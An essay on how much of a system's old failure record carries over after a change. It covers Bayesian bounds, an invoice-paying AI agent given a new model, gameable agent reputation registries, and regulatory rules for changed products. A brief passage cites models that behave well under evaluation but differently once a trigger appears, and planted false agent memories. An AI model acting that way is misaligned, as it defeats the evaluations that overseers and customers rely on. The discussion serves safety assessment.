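Littlewood and colleagues found that keeping the whole record, by using the old version's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new one, can be too optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In one example, the old version has a Beta distribution with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 900$, and the new version completes 10,000 tasks without a failure. This method gives an expected failure rate of 0.0083%, while the worst case is 0.0138%. After 100,000 tasks without a failure, the worst case is almost three times the method's estimate.

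Suppose the new version is known only to be no worse than the old one. If the old version was excellent, the new one may be only equally good, but if the old version was poor, the new one may be just good enough to pass the tests. Testing rules out a version like that less easily than a poor one, so clean results remove doubt more slowly than they would if the new version simply had the old distribution.

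### Why more old results stop helping

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) generalized this work. They count the old version's clean tasks explicitly and calculate how confident an assessor can be that the new failure rate is below a required limit. Their results also apply when the system stays the same and its environment changes.

A more recent study uses the method for such a change of environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The car's software doesn't change, and they leave software updates to future work. They start from these beliefs:

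- they are 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 0.01% of driving scenarios;
- they are 90% confident that the car is no worse in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total.

In one paper's example, the goal is to show that a car fails in at most 0.1% of summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in that claim is 84.4% without any winter driving and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The paper estimates that the 1,000 winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and that additional winter driving helps less and less.

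We can see why by writing down one prior that fits all their beliefs. It divides the possibilities into four cases, and the percentages on the right show how the evidence changes the probability of each.

| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Before any driving | After 200 clean summer scenarios | With 1,000 clean winter scenarios as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 70% | 72% | 85% |
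| 100% | 0.01% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Just above 0.1% | Just above 0.1% | 10% | 9% | 4% |
| 0% | Just above 0.1% | 10% | 9% | 11% |

Clean winter driving rules out the possibility that the car always fails in winter, and makes it less likely that the car sometimes does. But it can't lower the probability that the car is perfect in winter and not good enough in summer. That probability starts at 10% because the assessor is only 90% confident in "no worse".

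This prior also suggests that the published figures are too high. They are meant to be the lowest confidence that fits the stated beliefs, but here the total for the two cases with an acceptable summer rate is only 82.7% without the winter driving. With it, the total is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9999^{1200}}{0.7 \times 0.9999^{1200} + 0.1 \times 0.999^{1200} + 0.1 \times 0.999^{200}} \approx 84.7\%.$$

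Salako and colleagues' formula for such beliefs gives the same 84.7%. By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof, so it's hard to tell where the difference comes from. Either way, the old evidence carries over poorly, since it takes six to eight old scenarios to match one new one.

With still more winter driving, confidence in this example peaks at about 86% after roughly 2,200 winter scenarios, then falls. After 10,000 it is about 76%, lower than with no winter driving. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the car is perfect in winter, and the only car in this prior that is perfect in winter isn't good enough in summer.

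Salako and colleagues found the same pattern in their own examples. They expect readers to object that experience gives no reason to think an excellent old version makes a bad new one more likely. The calculation doesn't reflect this unless the assessor adds it as an assumption, for example by stating that confidence in "no worse" is the same whether the old failure rate is low, medium or high. When they added this assumption for three ranges of the old rate, long old records supported more confidence, but confidence still eventually fell. They suggest requiring the assumption for every possible range, a problem they had not yet solved.

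The invoice company therefore gains little by retrieving older logs from its archive. Once the old record is fairly long, the remaining doubt is about the update, and only evidence about the update or results from the new version can reduce it.

### Evidence that an update did no harm

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified the belief that a new version is no worse than the old one. But they, like Salako and colleagues, describe kinds of evidence for that belief, several of which depend on comparing components.

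The best case is a change that only adds a safeguard. Suppose the company keeps its model and adds a check to the bank tool, which refuses any account number that doesn't match the supplier's file. If $U_{\text{old}}$ and $U_{\text{new}}$ are the sets of invoices that each version would send to the wrong account, then

$$U_{\text{new}} \subseteq U_{\text{old}},$$

because the check can stop payments but can't start any. The new version is then no worse at avoiding misdirected payments, whatever the old rate was. Confidence should still be slightly below 100%, since added safety features have occasionally made systems less safe. The check may also block some correct payments, so the company can't use this argument for failures of that kind.

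A bug fix supports a weaker belief. Programmers who try to fix a fault succeed more often than they make things worse, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure for that belief. They warn that even a more reliable component can make a system less reliable if the component's specification doesn't match the system's requirements.

A new language model gives the company much less evidence. The company may know that the provider's newer models are generally better, but Salako and colleagues point out that such a belief is about a method's products in general, and any one of them may be an unlucky exception. The company could look at how its own earlier model updates turned out. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, similarly judge new software partly by the operating records of earlier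 products from the same development process.

Otherwise the company has to test the successor, for example by replaying the 4,000 old invoices through it, as in a paired equivalence test. If the successor also misdirects two payments, the company should be only 50% confident that the successor is no worse, because the evidence about the two versions is identical and either is equally likely to be the better one. If the successor misdirects none, that confidence should rise to 88%. Both figures are based on a uniform Beta prior and the assumption that the two sets of results are independent.

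An equivalence margin makes the belief easier to support. If each version has misdirected two payments, the company can be about 81% confident that the successor's rate is no more than 0.05 percentage points above the old one. It can use this weaker belief in the calculation if it adds the margin to the bound on the old rate, which raises the floor from 0.16% to 0.21%. It can't use the 95% from a passed non-inferiority test as its confidence, because that is how often the test would reject a bad version, not how likely this version is to be good.

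The company also must not count the same evidence twice. If the replay is its reason for believing that the successor is no worse, it can't also count the 4,000 replayed invoices among the successor's clean tasks. If the mix of suppliers has changed since then, the company also needs a separate reason to think that the new work is no harder. Littlewood and colleagues mention Ariane 5 as a case in which engineers wrongly believed that a new environment would be no harder.

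Given the two logs in the original example, there is only about a one in 800 chance that the updated agent is "no worse", meaning that its rate of misdirected payments is no higher than the old version's. Unless the company can show that a harder mix of invoices caused the increase, it should discard the old record of misdirected payments and use the estimate of 0.60%.

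## Rules for passing on a reputation or an approval after a change

The invoice company can decide how much of the old record to keep because it has the log and knows that the model changed. An outsider who wants to hire an agent usually sees only a name with a score, or an official approval. Reputations and approvals both need rules for what happens when something behind the name changes.

### Scores attached to a name

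Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, shows how such a score works. Each agent gets a permanent number. Clients rate the agent's work, and the registry stores the ratings under that number and can report their average. The number points to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where clients can reach it. The owner can edit this file or transfer the number to someone else without resetting the ratings.

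Suppose a firm's invoice agent has an average of 99 out of 100 from 1,000 ratings. The firm then installs a cheaper model whose work deserves only 60. After $k$ more ratings, the average is

$$\frac{1000 \times 99 + 60k}{1000 + k}.$$

After 100 more ratings the score is still above 95, and it falls to 90 only after 300. A longer record from before the change hides the change for longer.

Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering". It can happen without bad intentions, because providers routinely update the models behind agents without telling anyone. They also describe "clean-slate laundering", in which an operator abandons a name with bad ratings and registers a new one, and "fork laundering". In fork laundering, someone imitates a trusted agent's model by sending it many requests and learning from the answers, then modifies the copy and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

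Many reputation scores are unreliable even before an agent changes. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, when the registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from another account.

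Manipulating a score is also cheap. If ratings can't exceed 100, an agent with $n$ ratings and an average of $m$ can reach a threshold $\tau$ with

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau - m)}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

perfect ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 84 would need six of them to reach 90. The median agent needed only one, which cost between a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain.

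Xiong and colleagues also flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source, and these made up 59% to 91% of reviewers. Without these reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base, another of the three blockchains, would have no ratings left. Some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine, because unrelated people can share a funding source.

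They recommend replacing the average with a median, linking each rating to a verifiable payment or task, and making ratings more expensive as their influence grows. These measures would make fake ratings less useful, but a thousand honest ratings of the old model would still be weak evidence about its replacement. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes that agents instead publish a success rate together with the test behind it, the software version and an expiry date, such as 30 days later. Customers could also send tasks to which they already know the answers, which would help if the provider changed the model without changing the version number.

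The rule for updating a score also determines how many false reports an agent can make without losing influence. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) analyzes agents that report rule violations to one another. Each agent starts with a score of two thirds, and a report from an agent with at least that score can trigger an investigation. If true and false reports count equally, an agent can make one report in three false and keep this power forever. If each false report counted three times as much as a true one, the limit would be one in seven. A penalty that grows with every false report prevents agents from keeping this power while regularly making false reports, but it would eventually also ruin the score of an honest agent with a small, constant error rate.

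*AgentValve* (2026) points out that even an accurate score doesn't limit how much a customer can lose by relying on it. An agent could complete thousands of tiny jobs in a few hours, then misuse the reputation it earned in a single large one. Hu and colleagues call this "speed washing". The invoice company can prevent it by limiting the size of each payment, whatever the agent's score.

### The argument that agents cannot have a reputation

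Hu and colleagues think these problems go deeper than badly designed registries. A reputation system informs people about past behavior, but it also rewards and punishes. They identify four features of language-model agents that interfere with this:

- **No fixed boundary.** An agent is a collection of parts, and its operator can replace any of them while the name stays the same.
- **A changeable persona.** A new instruction can make the same model behave very differently. In one study they cite, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic.
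- **Detachable memory.** The model's weights don't change during use, and the operator can erase any notes about past mistakes. An attacker can also plant false memories, which succeeded 98.2% of the time in another study they cite.
- **Easy copying.** If someone shuts down a misbehaving agent, its operator can start an identical one within seconds.

They then list eight conditions that reputation depends on and argue that these features undermine all of them.

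| Condition | Why reputation needs it | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The ratings have to belong to the agent that the customer meets | No fixed boundary, easy copying |
| Costly identity | Offenders must not be able to start again for free | No fixed boundary, easy copying |
| Behavioral continuity | Past behavior has to predict future behavior | Changeable persona, no fixed boundary |
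| Repeated interaction | The same agent has to have future dealings to lose | Changeable persona, no fixed boundary |
| Observability | Others have to learn how the agent really behaves | Changeable persona, no fixed boundary |
| Memory | The agent and the community have to remember what happened | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad rating has to be costly to the agent | Detachable memory, easy copying |
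| Social learning | Others have to learn from what happens to offenders | Detachable memory, easy copying |

They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose identities may not share memories. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases, even though the identities share a single body, which an agent lacks.

Hu and colleagues conclude that rules should constrain agents in advance instead of punishing them afterward. They propose three mechanisms. The first ties an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. They consider cryptographic proofs like those in Binding Agent ID the most serious attempt at this so far. The second continuously monitors the agent's actions and compares them with what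 its operator declared it would do. The third automatically restricts or stops an agent that deviates.

These mechanisms combine component identity with a check on behavior, and they have the weaknesses of both. A reset after every change to the memory would leave the agent with almost no record, as hashing everything would. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this "granularity problem" and leave it open. Monitoring would catch a payment above a declared limit, but not a payment of the right size to the wrong account, unless the monitor could check the account number. Someone still has to decide how tight the restrictions should be, and evidence about how often the agent fails helps with that.

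### Objections to the argument

Companies, like AI agents, have no bodies or feelings, yet reputation works for them. Hu and colleagues reply that corporate reputation ultimately affects people, since shareholders lose money, employees lose jobs and executives may go to prison. That is a good reply for an agent that nobody owns, but most agents have a company behind them whose managers can suffer in the same way.

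A second objection is that customers can hold the operator responsible. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services with identifiable operators. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents and the responsible person gradually loses control. It fails completely if an agent has no owner, such as one that somebody abandoned while it was still running. Their strongest conclusion therefore applies to the open market of agents they expect, and much less to a company that runs its own invoice agent.

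They also consider whether better models will solve the problem. Training might make an agent's persona more stable, but an operator could still replace the model. Models that learned continuously from experience might remember a punishment, but their behavior would also keep changing. Both replies are convincing up to a point, but an operator who rarely changes anything would have a fairly stable agent in practice.

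Another objection is that a record can predict an agent's behavior even if the agent doesn't care about losing it. Proven-in-use arguments depend on this, since railway software, for example, doesn't care about its record either. The invoice agent's old failure rates became a poor guide when the company changed the model, and they would have been no better a guide if the agent had cared about its ratings.

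Hu and colleagues partly accept this. They think it is impossible to trust an agent's commitments, but that users can still rely on statistical regularities in its behavior, although silent updates and changing behavior make this less reliable. Such reliance does not require sensitivity to sanctions or social learning. It requires accurate observations and some reason to think that the agent still behaves as it did, which equivalence tests and component checks can provide.

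Deliberate deception would weaken this objection. Hu and colleagues cite research on models that behave well during evaluation and differently once a trigger appears. If an agent behaves well only while the sums are small, we can't use its record on small invoices to predict how it will handle a large one. A record of real payments of all sizes would be better evidence, but it still wouldn't cover a trigger that has never occurred.

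### Deterring the operator

The operator can also fear losing a reputation when the agent can't. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model when this fear is strong enough to keep the person or firm in control of an agent honest. In a simplified version of their model, cheating pays if

$$G > L + R + S,$$

where $G$ is the amount the controller can take at once, $L$ is the future profit that a good reputation would have brought, $R$ is the cost of starting again, and $S$ is any deposit the controller forfeits.

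Suppose a good reputation earns an operator 2,000 euros a month, and rebuilding it under a new name would take six months without profit and cost another 1,000 euros. An operator who cheats would therefore lose 13,000 euros. That is enough to deter the theft of a 10,000-euro payment, but deterring the theft of a 200,000-euro payment would also require a deposit of at least 187,000 euros. A good reputation tends to attract larger payments, which increases the temptation to cheat. Gatta and colleagues add that large deposits make honest work more expensive and can affect how much effort the operator puts into it.

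For a registered company, $L$ also includes lawsuits and lost customers in its other businesses, which strengthens deterrence. An anonymous account on a blockchain may lose very little. This supports Hu and colleagues' concern about agents without accountable owners, but also shows that the problem depends on who owns the agent as well as on how language models work.

Deterrence works best against deliberate cheating. The firm that installed a cheaper model may not know that the model sends more money to the wrong accounts than the old one did. The prospect of losing customers gives the firm a reason to test the new model, but doesn't show whether it makes such errors.

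### How regulators treat changed products

Regulators face a similar question when a company changes an approved product or sells a copy of one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that several industries follow some version of the principle that a new system must be no worse than the existing one. They add that these frameworks don't specify how much weight to give this judgment once new test results arrive.

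The rules for medicines, medical devices and AI systems all require checks on both what the product is and what it does, but they combine the two checks in different ways.

| Rule | What comes first | What the other check adds | Who has to provide the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic medicines | Components: the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form | Behavior: similar levels of the drug in the blood | The generic's manufacturer |
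| Biological medicines after a manufacturing change | Components: laboratory analysis of the product before and after | Behavior: tests of biological activity and, if doubts remain, studies in animals or patients | The manufacturer |
| US medical devices compared with an older device | Intended use, then components: whether the technology is the same | Behavior: performance data, mainly where the technology differs | The manufacturer |
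| US devices with a change plan | Whether the plan covers the change | Behavior: tests with pass marks set in advance | The manufacturer, first for the plan and then for each update |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | Whether the original assessment foresaw the change | Whether the change affects compliance or the intended purpose | The provider, or whoever becomes the provider by making the change |

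### Generic medicines

A company that wants to sell a generic medicine in the United States normally has to show that the medicine has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form as the original, and that patients take it in the same way. A tablet's fillers and dyes may differ. The rule therefore starts with component identity, but only for the components that pharmacologists expect to matter.

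The same ingredient can still work differently if, for example, one tablet dissolves more slowly. The manufacturer therefore has to show *bioequivalence*, usually by giving both products to a few dozen healthy volunteers at different times. Researchers take repeated blood samples and calculate each volunteer's total exposure to the drug and the drug's peak concentration in their blood. For both measures, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's has to lie between 80% and 125%.

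This is TOST applied to logarithms. If $R$ is the observed ratio, $s$ is the standard error of its logarithm and $t$ is the appropriate value from the t distribution, both ends of the interval have to satisfy

$$-0.223 \le \ln R \pm ts \le 0.223.$$

The limits are symmetrical on this scale because 125% is the inverse of 80%.

The whole interval has to fit within the rule's limits, so in practice a generic has less room than the 20% shortfall people sometimes think the rule allows. Suppose 24 volunteers take both products and each person's measurements vary by about 20% from one occasion to the next. An observed ratio of 95% gives an interval from 86% to 105%, which passes. A ratio of 88% gives an interval from 79.8% to 97.1%, which fails because it extends below 80%. When Barbara Davit and other FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 such studies in 2009, the average difference in total exposure was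 only about 3.6%.

The margin can also depend on how dangerous a difference would be. For drugs where a small change in dose can cause serious harm, the European Medicines Agency narrows the range for total exposure to 90–111%. The invoice company's tighter margin for misdirected payments follows the same principle.

The manufacturer of a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the large clinical trials of the original medicine. If the same ingredient reaches the blood in similar amounts and at a similar speed, pharmacologists expect it to have the same effects, including side effects too rare to appear among 24 volunteers. This inference is reasonable because of the component check, since two different ingredients could reach the same concentration in the blood and have completely different effects.

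The comparison with agents fails here because the company has replaced the invoice agent's model, which is the nearest thing the agent has to an active ingredient. Nobody knows of a simple measurement, comparable to a blood level, that would predict all the failures of a new model. A successful test on invoices therefore doesn't support conclusions about untested tasks the way a bioequivalence study supports conclusions about untested side effects.

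Blood levels also provide much more information per test than rare failures do. If the company required evidence that the ratio of the two versions' misdirected-payment rates was between 80% and 125%, it would need at least 109 misdirected payments from each version, even if the observed rates were equal. At the old rate of 0.05%, that would take about 218,000 invoices per version, or 18 years of work.

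### Biological medicines after a manufacturing change

Living cells produce biological medicines such as antibodies and some hormones. The molecules are so large and variable that even two batches from the same factory are not identical. A manufacturer that changes its process, for example by moving to a larger tank, therefore could not meet a standard of strict component identity.

The international guideline ICH Q5E, which regulators and drug companies agreed on in 2004, sets out a *comparability exercise* for this situation. The manufacturer first identifies which properties of the product the change could affect. It then compares the structure, purity, biological activity and stability of batches made before and after the change. The routine tests that every batch has to pass are usually not enough, because the manufacturer chose them to monitor normal production and they may miss the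 effects of this change.

The two products have to be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer has to know enough about any differences to conclude that they won't make the medicine less safe or effective. If laboratory results don't settle this, the manufacturer has to do further studies in animals or patients. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on how much the change could affect and how well scientists understand the medical consequences of a given property.

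The case of Eprex, a medicine for anemia, shows that this link can be hard to predict. In 1998 its manufacturer replaced the stabilizer in the version it sold outside the United States. Some patients later almost stopped producing red blood cells because they developed antibodies that attacked both the medicine and their own hormone. Charles Bennett and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the new version caused about 18 such cases per 100,000 patient-years, compared with 6 for the old version. Scientists have disagreed about the exact mechanism, including whether the new stabilizer drew substances out of the syringes' rubber stoppers.

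The active ingredient hadn't changed, and the increase was too small for an ordinary trial to detect. By the rule of three, researchers would need almost 17,000 patient-years without a case to show that the rate was below 18 per 100,000. This is a reason to keep monitoring a changed system even after it passes both checks.

Of the rules for medicines, ICH Q5E is closest to the invoice company's situation, because the same organization modifies its own product. But it applies to manufacturers who can compare the product before and after the change, for example by keeping old batches in a freezer. The invoice company has only the old version's log. Biochemists also have decades of experience with how particular properties of a protein affect patients, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model's weights lead to misdirected payments.

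### Substantial equivalence for US medical devices

In the United States, most medical devices that need FDA review before sale go through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer compares its device with one already legally on the market, known as the *predicate*. The new device is "substantially equivalent" if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics as the predicate. If the technological characteristics differ, the device can still qualify, but the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the new technology doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

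So the check on technology determines how much evidence of behavior the manufacturer needs. If the FDA isn't convinced, the device can't go on sale by this route. The invoice agent's new model would probably count as different technology with the same intended use, so under a similar rule the company would have to show by testing that the new version is as safe as the old one. The five misdirected payments would be strong evidence that the new version is less safe.

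Because a newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next one, small differences can accumulate. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the predicates of a metal hip implant made by DePuy and found a family tree of 95 devices going back more than five decades. DePuy had recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. Small differences can accumulate in the same way when each version of an agent is compared only with the one before it.

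After clearance, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change is that significant, and must document that judgment. Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen would not normally require a new 510(k), although it would change the program's hash.

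### Plans for future changes

Makers of AI devices may want to retrain their software several times a year, and a new FDA submission each time would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let them ask the FDA to authorize a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. A later change that follows the plan doesn't need another submission.

According to FDA guidance from December 2024, such a plan for AI software should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results an update must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. An update that fails its tests can't go ahead under the plan.

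The law also limits the gradual drift that can occur with predicates. Another manufacturer that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan, so all later comparisons have a fixed baseline.

The invoice company could write a similar plan while the old model is still available. The plan might allow a newer model from the same provider if the company replays 4,000 stored invoices, the new model meets a separate margin for each kind of failure, and clerks approve every payment until the new model has completed a set number of live tasks. A change to the bank tool would fall outside the plan and need a separate decision.

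But the FDA's plans are designed for manufacturers that control the changes and can describe them beforehand. A device maker decides when to retrain its own software and on what data. The invoice company usually learns about a new model when the provider announces it, and knows little about how the model was trained. The company could still specify the tests in advance, but not the change.

The company also judges its own application. A device maker has to convince the FDA, which doesn't earn more if the update goes ahead, but the finance department saves on clerks if it decides the new version is good enough. Giving the decision to someone outside the department would help, provided that person has the power to refuse.

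### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a *conformity assessment* before the systems go on the market. The assessment covers risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and safety functions in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

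Article 3 of the Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change made after the system is placed on the market or put into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, and the Act's preamble describes it as a new AI system. The preamble gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of one that may affect compliance.

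Under the Act, a new component is not enough to make a change a substantial modification. The change must also be unplanned and affect compliance or purpose, so the test requires more than a difference in component identity. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exemption resembles the American change plans.

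These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

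One difficult case in Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) involves a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's human resources department then uses the system to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds an analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the original assessment anticipated them. By making them, the retailer may become the system's legal provider and have to do the new assessment itself. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank that received support or input for the project from members including Apple and Microsoft.

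Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the system on the latest applications, which could slightly change its performance for different groups. The department might also lower the score that applicants need for the shortlist. A check on components would find the same code, even though the system now selects different people.

Schnurr also considers a case much like the invoice agent's update, in which a vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such a replacement, or whether the exception for continuous learning applies. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment. If "newer versions of the model" were a sufficient description, a provider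 could plan for a change without knowing anything about how the new version would behave. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June 2026.

The rule also needs an original assessment to compare with. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually don't have one, because they have no single intended purpose. An office assistant that becomes able to use tools and plan its own work may start to contribute to hiring decisions even though nobody deployed it for that. The invoice company could avoid this problem by recording what its agent is for and how well it performs before giving it any independence.

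Schnurr's hospital example shows how an acceptable update to one system can harm another. System A estimates a patient's risk of complications before an operation, and System C uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterward. A's provider recalibrates A on newer patient data, following a plan declared in advance. The update makes A more accurate for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But A's risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the hospital tested C with the old ones. C may therefore give worse warnings, even though its own components have not changed.
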